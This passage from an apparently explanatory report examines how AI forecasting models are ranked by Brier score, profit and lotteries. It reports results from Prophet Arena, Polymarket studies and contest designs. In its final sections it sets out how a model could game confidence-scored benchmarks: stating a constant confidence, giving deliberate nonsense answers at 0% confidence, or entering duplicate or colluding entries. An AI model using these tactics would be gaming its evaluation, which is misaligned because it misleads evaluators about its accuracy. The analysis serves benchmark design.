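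Gu and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching set of stakes with which a forecaster who beats the price under that rule can expect to profit, provided liquidity loss does not exceed the distance term. They also prove that any essentially different way of staking will lose money on average in some case where the forecaster beats the price.

For a single yes-or-no contract, the second theorem adds little. A forecast that beats the price must be on the right side of it, so any stake on that side has a positive expected profit. Stakes matter more when a forecaster's edge is an average over many markets. Suppose five contracts cost 50 cents each. On four of them, a forecaster says 49% and the true probability is 60%. On the fifth, she correctly says 80%. Her average Brier score beats the market's, but if she buys one contract in each market on the side her forecast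 favors, she has an expected loss of 10 cents overall. She loses an average of 10 cents on each of the four, however slightly her forecast differs from the price, and gains an average of 30 cents on the fifth. With the Brier-matched stakes, she has an expected gain of 17 cents because she bets almost nothing on the four.

With three or more outcomes, even a well-known method can fail. The Kelly criterion, published by John Kelly in 1956, sets the stakes that would make a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run if her probabilities were right. Gu and colleagues test it on this event:

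| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the prices are, as measured by the Brier score. A Kelly bettor, who divides her money in proportion to her forecast, gets back only 72 cents per dollar on average. The Brier-matched stakes have a positive expected profit.

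That verdict depends on the choice of scoring rule. When an outcome happens, a Kelly bettor's money is multiplied by the probability she gave it divided by its price, so the logarithm of her money grows by her log score minus the market's. If her expected log score is higher than the market's, Kelly betting therefore has a positive expected profit. The forecaster in this example has a lower expected log score than the market, −2.73 compared with −2.09, because she gave the most likely outcome a probability of only 4%.

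### Three rankings of the same models

Prophet Arena's results show how much rankings can differ between metrics. Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 models and model settings on 1,367 events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. Every model was given the same news and market prices. The table shows seven of the 24 entries, which are the 23 models and settings plus the market price. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A return below $1 is a loss.

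| Entry | Brier score (rank) | Calibration error (rank) | Return per $1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | $0.943 (6) |
| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | $0.899 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | $0.959 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | $0.864 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | $0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | $0.970 (2) |
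| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | $0.884 (14) |

No model broke even, but DeepSeek-R1 lost less money than Grok 4, which was close to the top on Brier score. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Much of the ranking by return is due to chance. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return ran from $0.89 to $1.08, a range that includes the returns of half the other models. When Yang and colleagues divided returns by their volatility, a common adjustment for risk, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first to 14th and o3 took first place. The intervals for Brier scores were much narrower relative to the differences between strong and weak models.

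### Betting in proportion to disagreement

Gu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, simulated several staking methods on 94,453 forecasts from 18 models and prompt variants. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed that bets did not move them. With Brier-matched stakes, ten of the 18 made money, six of them by a statistically significant amount. This table splits six of the results into their two sources, as percentages of the money staked. The letters mark different prompts.

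| Model | Score gap | Distance from price | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −23.8 | +23.6 | −0.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | +32.0 | −5.5% |

GPT-5.5 (B) made a significant profit even though its forecasts scored worse than the market's prices. Qwen 3.5+ had the worst Brier score relative to the market of all 18 forecasters, yet it ranked ninth on return. Its 5.6% return could have been due to chance.

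Returns depended as much on the size of the stakes as on the choice of model. With equal stakes on every market, Claude Fable 5's return would have fallen from 29% to about 2%. Gu and colleagues report that Kelly betting lost the entire bankroll for 17 of the 18 models and multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's more than twelvefold. But their test put Kelly betting at a disadvantage. The formula they print sizes No bets as if they were Yes bets, and they let models borrow when a stake exceeded the bankroll. If a Yes contract costs 90 cents and a model values it at 10 cents, their formula would stake eight times the bankroll on No, while the standard formula would stake 89% of it.

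In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues held accuracy fixed by creating four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score on the same markets. The forecasters differed in how far they strayed from the market price and how often their boldest forecasts were right. When their shared score was better than the market's, their returns with Brier-matched stakes ranged from 38% to 49%. When it was worse by the same margin, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

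Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026 to test whether the method would work despite fees and thin markets. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. By their decomposition, 72 of the 80 percentage points came from the score gap and only 8 from distance, so the profit in this case mostly reflected accuracy. They present the pilot as a feasibility test, not as evidence of a reliable trading advantage. One of the five researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, which has an interest in showing that good forecasters can profit there.

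The pilot also kept adjusting its positions instead of holding every contract until the event resolved. A trader who does this can profit by predicting the next price, even if her forecast of the event is no more accurate than the market's.

### Contests in which AI models trade

Other contests let the models choose their own stakes. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with returns between −16.0% and −30.8%, so a model that never traded would have won.

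The same six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for about half as long. The difference in average losses is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on Kalshi. The models also chose from a fixed list of 29 types of market on Kalshi but could search the whole of Polymarket. In a separate three-day trial with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and gained 6.02% on Polymarket.

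Zhang and colleagues say that account value cannot be manipulated through prompt engineering or contaminated training data. Forecasting future events does solve the contamination problem, but a participant can still raise its chances of finishing first by taking more risk, as in other winner-take-all contests. Prediction Arena limits this by capping each position at 15% of the account.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, isolated the effect of stakes by replaying one set of archived Polymarket forecasts under five betting rules.

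| Rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that favours a bet | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same bets, stakes in proportion to disagreement with the price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 only when the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 after filters for confidence, liquidity and risk | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same filters, stakes of up to a quarter of the Kelly amount | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, but one rule still made a profit from them. The rule that did worst closely resembles the Brier-matched stakes that worked best for Gu and colleagues' accurate models. The results differ because the theorem's guarantee applies only to forecasters who beat the price. For a forecaster who doesn't, staking more on larger disagreements with the price means staking more on larger mistakes. With only 42 trades, some of them valued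 at current prices because the events had not resolved, the 15.9% gain could easily be luck.

Training a model to be more accurate can also reduce its profit. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made a model better at predicting outcomes but worse at trading. The most accurate version lost 14.8%. Trading costs are part of the problem. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past trading on Kalshi and found that trading a lot could lose money through fees and failed bets.

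In Alpha Arena, run by the US research lab Nof1, models trade real money in financial markets without human intervention, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Share and cryptocurrency prices never settle at 0 or 1, so we can't use a Brier score to check whether a profit came from good forecasts.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) is the largest record of this kind of trading. It covers 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group of agents that traded mostly simulated money from June to August 2026. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices. The same model, Qwen3-235B, ran all 3,505 accounts in the first group, with money and instructions from different users. A profit leaderboard would still have ranked some of these accounts above others, so a high rank may not reflect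 better forecasts.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

People's results show a similar mix of influences. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. About 40% of users made money, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review. An online summary with the same title as the study (2026) gives the total number of users as 2.4 million. These figures imply that roughly 10,000 accounts made three-quarters of the gains.

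The concentration of profits alone doesn't show who forecasts well. Someone who bets $1 million with a tiny edge will out-earn thousands of better forecasters who bet $10. Consistent results from month to month would be better evidence of skill, but Akey and colleagues found only modest consistency. They warn that even this may reflect which users are in the sample. For example, if losing traders tend to quit, those who remain will look more consistent than traders in general.

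Winners and losers differed most clearly in how they traded. Successful traders tended to use limit orders, which execute only at a chosen price or better, while unsuccessful traders tended to use market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available. According to the online summary, about one in five losing traders had been right about the direction but lost money mainly through poor execution. A profit ranking places those people below traders who knew less about the events but waited for better prices. Akey and colleagues also examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain their results.

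### How many questions reveal a small edge?

A leaderboard can compare forecasters with the market without involving money. Foresight Arena, a benchmark for AI agents described by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, collects probabilities on Polymarket questions and calculates an "Alpha Score", which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's:

Alpha Score = (m − y)² − (r − y)²

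An agent that copies the market price scores zero, as on ForecastBench's market questions. If the price is 60 cents and the agent forecasts 80%, it scores +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it does not. As with Metaculus's Peer score, an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and the size of a bet doesn't affect the score. An agent could in principle trade to make the price less accurate just before the deadline, but Foresight Arena's preference for heavily traded markets would make that expensive.

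Small edges take a long time to detect. The score can be rewritten as m² − r² + 2y(r − m), in which only y is uncertain, so its standard deviation on one question is

2 × |r − m| × √(p(1 − p))

For an event with even odds and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points, that value is 0.15. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real edge at the usual 5% significance level.

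| True edge in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. In the published leaderboard, which simulates agents rather than testing real models, three agents with better information than the market had average edges of 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 questions. None of these edges was statistically distinguishable from zero.

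Real contests run into the same limit. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. If the two teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

### The case for ranking by profit

Profit rewards knowing something that the market price doesn't already reflect, which an ordinary Brier ranking can miss. In Prophet Arena, the market price came third of 24 on Brier score, and the models had access to that price. A model that repeated it would have beaten almost every other entry without adding any information, but it would have made no money by trading. Zhang and colleagues defend profit on these grounds, arguing that buying a contract at 99 cents shows almost nothing about a forecaster,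 while buying at 20 cents and being right shows that she knew something the crowd did not. One such win is weak evidence, since a correctly priced 20-cent contract pays out one time in five, but a long run of them would be impressive.

Some evidence also suggests that accurate prices come from informed traders. Tradebytes (2026) reports on a study in which 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of Polymarket prices towards correct outcomes, while the vast majority lost money. And someone who wants a model to trade cares about its profit after fees, which also reflects its skill at choosing stakes and waiting for good prices.

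The Alpha Score also gives no credit for copying, so it has part of this advantage. Neither is a good measure of accuracy where the market is already right. A perfect forecaster earns nothing when the market price is also perfect, though she could be very useful to someone with questions that no market covers.

However, profit can reveal skill sooner than the Alpha Score. With Brier-matched stakes and no fees, the profit on each question is the Alpha Score plus (r − m)², an amount the trader knows before the outcome. The two measures therefore vary equally by chance, but a forecaster whose probabilities are correct has an expected profit twice as large as her expected Alpha Score. If she disagrees with the price by 10 percentage points each time, detecting her profit would take about 155 questions, compared with about 620 for her Alpha Score. But the profit shows only that she tends to be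 on the right side of the price, which was also true of the forecaster who said 90% when the true probability was 60%.

An organiser could collect probabilities and place all the bets by one published rule, so that differences in trading skill don't affect the ranking. But if that rule were the Brier-matched stake at a fixed price, participants would maximise their expected profit by reporting 0% or 100%. If they instead paid the rising prices of an automated market maker, they would maximise it by reporting their true probabilities, and their profit would equal their Alpha Score.

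## Can a contest make honest forecasting the best way to win?

A contest can make honest forecasting the best way to win, but the designs proven to do this choose the winner partly at random. The best forecaster is therefore less likely to win, and may need far more questions than most contests have to win reliably.

### Paying everyone for their score

The simplest fix is to pay every participant in proportion to a proper score instead of rewarding a single winner. A participant who wants the most money on average then has no reason to misreport their forecast.

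Dividing a fixed budget among forecasters in proportion to their scores brings the distortion back. The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and her only rival reports 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and she gets the whole budget, even with a rather poor forecast. She therefore cares mostly about her score if it does happen. Reporting 50% earns her 71% of the money on average, and reporting 80% earns her 74%.

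Subtracting avoids this problem. Kilgour and Gerchak published a rule in 2004 that compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others, much as Metaculus's Peer score does. With n participants, each receives

(budget / n) × (1 + S − average S of the others)

The payments always add up to the budget, and a forecaster's report affects only her own S. But the reward for skill is small. If 100 people share $10,000, someone whose score is 0.02 above the others' average gets $102, while an average participant gets $100. Anyone who opens a second account gets nearly $100 more. The organiser also has to make 100 payments, which can be a legal and administrative nuisance.

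### Turning payments into odds

Witkowski and colleagues use the same formula to award a single prize. In effect, each dollar becomes a lottery ticket:

chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + S − average S of the others)

No forecaster's chance of winning is negative, because S lies between 0 and 1, and the chances add up to 1. A forecaster's chance rises linearly with her proper score, so she maximises it by forecasting honestly. Her attitude to risk, which worried Savage, no longer matters, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

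In the earlier example, one forecaster believes the probability is 80% and the other believes it is 90%. In an ordinary contest, the first could raise her chance of winning from 20% to 80% by reporting 100% instead of 80%. The table shows her chances in the lottery if her rival reports 90%.

| Her report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
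| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Exaggerating now lowers her chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The reduction equals the squared difference between her report and her belief, divided by the number of entrants. With 100 entrants, the same exaggeration would lower her chance by only 0.04 percentage points, so honesty is still the best strategy, but only slightly.

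A contest needs some randomness to make honesty strictly better than every other report. Suppose a contest on one yes-or-no question has a fixed rule and the rivals' reports are known. Any report a forecaster makes then wins always, only on Yes, only on No, or never. She has more than four possible reports, so at least two of them win in the same cases. If she believes one of the two, she loses nothing by reporting the other. Witkowski and colleagues prove this for any number of questions. Their result means that a fixed rule can't always penalise misreporting, but it doesn't imply that she would gain by misreporting.

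### A point for each question

With several questions, the event lottery works like this:

1. Once a question resolves, calculate every forecaster's chance from the formula above.
2. Draw one forecaster using those chances and give her a point.
3. After the last question, award the prize to whoever has the most points, breaking ties at random.

Honesty is the best strategy here under an assumption that Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. Each forecaster must believe that the outcome of one question and her rivals' reports on it give her no information about the other questions. She may still think that her rivals are better forecasters than she is, or that they forecast some questions better than others.

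The assumption matters because an extra point helps a forecaster win only when the contest is close. Suppose two questions concern the same election, and the forecasting contest is more likely to be close if a certain candidate wins. To improve her chance of winning the prize, a forecaster should then report a higher probability of that candidate winning than she believes, because her score is more likely to decide the prize if the candidate wins.

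In a variant that does not need the assumption, the organiser picks one question at random and gives the whole prize to the winner of that question's lottery. Honest forecasting is then the best strategy however the questions are related, but adding questions does not reduce the role of luck. Among 100 entrants, a forecaster who beats the others' average score by 0.05 would have a 1.05% chance of winning.

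Related questions also limit how much any contest can reveal about forecasters' skill. Witkowski and colleagues imagine one forecaster who reports 40% on every question and another who reports 60%. If all the questions are bound to resolve the same way, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one about which forecaster is better.

### The price in luck

The event lottery adds luck, which can greatly reduce a better forecaster's chance of winning. The earlier expert knew each event's 60% odds, while her rivals always said 50%. By reporting honestly, she won an ordinary contest of 100 questions 82% of the time. In the event lottery against one such rival, she has a 50.5% chance of winning each point, so she would win the prize only about 54% of the time after 100 questions. She would need roughly 8,400 questions to get back to 82%.

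More entrants make this worse. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) consider one perfect forecaster among rivals who are certain and always wrong. With 99 such rivals, she has a 2% chance of winning the point for each question, and each rival has just under a 1% chance. Over 100 questions she can expect two points, while the luckiest rival will probably have at least four.

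However, the lottery is sometimes better at finding the best forecaster. As Witkowski and colleagues point out, a perfect forecaster may have no chance of winning an ordinary contest. If an event has a 50% chance and three people report 10%, 50% and 90%, the one who correctly reports 50% can't come first. In a single-question lottery, she would have a 39% chance of winning and the others 31% each.

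### A weighted draw

Frongillo and colleagues looked for a contest that needs fewer questions and found one in online learning, the study of algorithms that repeatedly decide which of several advisers to follow. Their main example, called multiplicative weights, adds up each forecaster's S over all the questions and draws the winner once, with

chance of winning proportional to e^(η × total S)

The organiser chooses η. If η is large, the top scorer almost always wins and the old incentives return. If η is small, one question barely changes anyone's chance of winning, and the curve is almost straight over so small a change. A forecaster's best report is then nearly honest, for the same reason as between two evenly matched contestants. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief is a mistake, whatever her rivals do. They assume she regards the questions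 as independent and doesn't revise her beliefs after seeing other people's forecasts.

The table applies their formulas to a contest with 100 entrants. It shows how many questions are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the winner's true beliefs have an expected Brier score within 0.1 of the best.

| Contest | Questions sufficient for the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contest, if everyone were honest | 1,500 |
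| Event lottery, by its inventors' proof | 18 million |
| Event lottery, by Frongillo and colleagues' proof | 440,000 |
| Weighted draw | 170,000 |

These figures are worst-case upper bounds, and a typical contest might need far fewer questions. But a margin of 0.1 is generous, about twice the gap between the best and worst models in the Polymarket experiment. A margin of 0.01 would multiply every figure by 100. March Machine Learning Mania originally scored 63 games, and even MMLU has only 14,042 questions.

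The weighted draw's requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants, while the event lottery's grows slightly faster than the number itself. By these formulas, the weighted draw has the lower requirement only in contests with about 40 entrants or more, because its small η makes its constant large. The guarantee in the table uses an η of 0.0025, which keeps reports within 1 percentage point of beliefs. With that η, a forecaster who led her only rival by 10 points of total S would win just 50.6% of the time.

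An organiser could choose a larger η and accept less honest forecasts in exchange for a more reliable winner. Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping the low scorers before the draw, which should allow a larger η. Frongillo and colleagues also see a reason to choose a smaller η, because people may waste effort working out small misreports instead of improving their forecasts.

Exact honesty leads to larger losses than near honesty in a related problem, where an organiser picks one forecaster to follow on each new question and every forecaster wants to be picked. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adapted the event lottery to this problem. Honesty is strictly best in their version, even for forecasters who plan many rounds ahead, again under belief independence. Over T questions, the organiser's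 extra loss relative to following the best forecaster grows roughly as √(T × n), compared with √(T × log n) for the weighted draw. They suspect, but have not proved, that no exactly honest method can do much better.

### Scoring against the best of the crowd

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a contest meant to reduce luck instead of adding it. The paper attributes the distorted incentives to noisy outcomes. If an event had a 5% chance and happened anyway, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88, even though her forecast was excellent. The contest, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", scores her against an estimate of the true probability. If that estimate is 4%, her penalty is only 0.0004.

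WOMAC builds the estimate from the other entrants' forecasts. To score a forecaster on one question, it sets aside her forecasts and that question's outcome. It then selects the other entrants who did best on the remaining questions, typically the top 5%, and averages their forecasts on the question being scored. Her penalty is the squared distance between her forecast and that average, and the entrant with the lowest total penalty wins. The same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner.

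Two theorems motivate the design. One shows that honest forecasting would be an equilibrium if the organiser could score people against the true probabilities. The other shows that scoring against a less noisy reference gives the best forecaster a better chance of winning. Both assume that the questions are independent and alike, that forecasters' errors are independent of each other, and that forecasts scatter symmetrically around the truth. The last assumption fits poorly near 0% and 100%, unless people report on a scale without limits, such as log odds.

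Neither theorem shows that WOMAC itself makes honest forecasting the best strategy, and Srinivasan and colleagues say its incentives are hard to analyse directly. Because WOMAC uses no randomness, the theorem of Witkowski and colleagues applies to it, so honesty can't be strictly best for every belief a forecaster might hold.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC's accuracy on data from two past tournaments. The 2023 contest run by the popular blog Astral Codex Ten supplied 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US intelligence research programme, supplied 304 active participants and 58 questions. In each of 150 rounds, the researchers scored people on 5 to 40 questions and checked how well those scores predicted their Brier scores on 10 other questions.

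WOMAC scores correlated better with later performance than ordinary Brier scores did in both datasets. The gain was smaller in the Hybrid data, and it shrank as the number of questions grew. Cutting the Astral Codex Ten field to 100 people made little difference. This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently when questions are scarce. But a correlation across the whole field doesn't show how often the best forecaster comes first, and the paper does not report that figure. Also, none of the participants was trying to win under WOMAC's rules.

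People scored by WOMAC might try to predict the leading forecasters' answers instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely to be a problem, because WOMAC chooses the reference group by its accuracy on real outcomes. This protects a good forecaster from being scored against an inaccurate group, but even an accurate group can lack information she has. Suppose the best forecasters say 20%, she has learned something that justifies 90%, and the event happens. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she gets 0.01 and they get 0.64. Under WOMAC, she gets 0.49 and they get almost zero. If she expects this, she will report something closer to 20%, and the contest will lose her information. On questions with a public market price, copying the price would probably do very well.

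### Who uses them

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition had ever used the event lottery or the weighted draw, which they attributed partly to the randomness. The event lottery is easy enough to run in a spreadsheet, but a contestant who has the best score and loses the draw will feel cheated, even if the mathematics is sound. A leaderboard would also be hard to defend if repeating the draw could change which model came top.

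WOMAC avoids that objection, but no forecasting platform or AI benchmark appears to have adopted it either. Metaculus comes closest to paying everyone for their score, but it squares totals, so the reward is not proportional to the score.

### Entrants who cooperate

All these designs treat each entrant as a separate competitor, and cooperation undermines them. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) studies forecasters who share their winnings. Suppose two partners believe 20% and 80%. Whatever happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) add up to 0.68 if both report honestly and 0.50 if both report 50%. The partners gain without risk, and the organiser learns neither belief.

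Chun and Shachter prove the same for the competitive scores behind the event lottery, as long as at least one forecaster is outside the group. With one outsider, the partners in this example would raise their joint chance of winning each point by 3 percentage points. Their gain grows with the square of their disagreement, so they gain most from hiding their separate forecasts when those forecasts would be most useful to the organiser.

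Later work removed some of these opportunities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents payment rules that make honesty the best strategy for each individual and prevent groups from making a riskless profit, although a group might still gain on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents rules that prevent average gains as well. These rules are for paying forecasters, so they don't directly fix the incentives in a contest with one prize.

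### When one company enters many models

A company with several models on a leaderboard is a group of this kind, and it needs no secret agreement. If its models disagree, it can submit their average under every name and improve its odds in the event lottery. Readers would then be unable to tell from the leaderboard which model is better.

Entering duplicates of a model improves a company's chance of winning a lottery, even if every copy forecasts honestly. In an ordinary contest, identical copies get the same score, so 27 are worth no more than one, but in a lottery each copy gets its own ticket. Suppose one company enters 27 copies, the number of versions Meta tested privately on Arena, and nine rivals enter one model each. If all the models are equally good, the first company has a 75% chance of winning. If its model is worse than the others by 0.05 in Brier score, it still wins a single-question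 lottery 74% of the time. Awarding points over many questions would eventually favour the better models, but slowly. After 1,000 questions, a better model would lead a given copy by only 1.4 points on average, while each total would be about 28 and typically vary by 5 through chance. The weighted draw also gives every copy its own ticket.

WOMAC has a different weakness, because it can average away errors only if they are independent, and versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 models enter a contest with 100 questions, and every event has a 60% chance of happening. One company's 27 versions all forecast 70%, and the other 73 models correctly forecast 60%. There is about a 13% chance that more than 65 of the events happen, in which case the 27 versions will have the best Brier scores. They will then also fill WOMAC's reference group, so each version will get a perfect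 score for matching the others, and the company will win by luck under WOMAC just as it would in an ordinary contest.

An organiser could limit both problems by treating each company as one entrant, giving it one ticket in any lottery and leaving its models out of the reference group used to score its other models. The organiser would need to know who is behind each entry. Even then, entries from different companies may share errors, because many developers build on the same openly available models.

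## What can still be gamed when models are scored on their stated confidence?

A benchmark can require a model to give an answer and the probability that the answer is right. A grader marks the answer, and the organiser compares the stated probability with the mark. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, the model chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting. If the score depends only on how well the probability matches the mark, a model can score well by giving answers that are almost certainly wrong and stating a probability near zero.

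### Calibration error and the constant answer

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The organiser sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

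Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 30% confidence, of which 12 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

The model got 57 of the 100 answers right. If it had given 57% confidence every time, all its answers would fall in one bin where confidence matched accuracy, and its calibration error would be zero. But its confidence would no longer help users tell which answers to trust. The Brier score correctly ranks the original confidences above the constant 57%, at 0.21 versus 0.245 (lower is better).

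A model that gives nearly the same confidence on every question can also appear well calibrated if that confidence happens to match its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a model that gave a confidence of 85% to 100% on nearly every question in every dataset. It appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time.

An organiser can expose a model that states the same confidence for every answer by also publishing how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Any such model gets 50%, the same as chance, while the model that said 90% or 30% gets 72%.

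### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark that reports calibration error beside accuracy. Scale AI, which created it with the Center for AI Safety, asks each model for a final answer and a confidence, and ranks models by accuracy (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Calibration error is calculated by grouping answers into bins by stated confidence, squaring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the root, which gives large gaps more weight. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, uses the same method.

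The table gives results as of 1 May 2026 from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, which takes them from Scale. The last column shows the error each model would have had if its stated confidence had been 85% on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always said 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 41 |
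| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 61 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 77 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 80 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 81 |

The last two columns have similar values for most models. Calibration error is much lower at the top of the table than at the bottom, but that would happen even if every model were equally confident and the better ones got more questions right. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that newer models' stated confidence better reflects what they can and can't answer.

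By late November 2026, the leader on Scale's table had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The second-placed model had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. It may have stated lower confidence mainly on the questions it got wrong, or on every question. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported much lower calibration errors for both models than for their predecessors, and either explanation could account for that improvement too.

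### The perfect score for a wrong answer

The Brier score penalizes the constant answer, but guessing with low stated confidence can still beat some models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the Brier score of 15 models' stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best at 0.103, and a human tester got 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

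A model could get a perfect Brier score of zero by answering "banana" to every question with 0% confidence, because every answer would be wrong and its confidence would match its accuracy on every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that this model would also have zero calibration error, while a model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, 100%.

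If only the Brier score counts, a model has a strong incentive to replace uncertain answers with deliberate nonsense and report 0% confidence in them. An answer with probability p of being right, reported honestly, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a 50% answer. Nonsense reported at 0% confidence scores 0, the best possible score. *ConfidenceBench* shows accuracy next to the Brier score, so its readers would notice the lower accuracy. A single combined ranking or a training program needs a formula that prevents this substitution.

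### Adding a point for the right answer

Damani and colleagues add one point for a correct answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

The model expects p from the first term. It expects to lose p(1 − p) + (q − p)² through the second, as in the earlier calculation for the Brier score. The difference is

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

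The best report is q = p, which gives an expected score of p². This score rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The table applies this to a question where the model has two candidate answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance.

| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
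| 60% answer, says 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 60% answer, says 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 30% answer, says 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Certain error, says 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

This reward is twice the sum of the threshold scores derived earlier, so using it amounts to testing the model at every possible penalty for errors. One point is also the smallest bonus that works. With a half-point bonus, a model would score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, than by honestly reporting its confidence in an answer that has less than a 50% chance of being right.

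The log score can reward deliberate errors. If a model gets one point for a right answer plus the log score of its stated confidence, an honest 50% answer scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. An answer the model knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores zero. The model therefore scores higher on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

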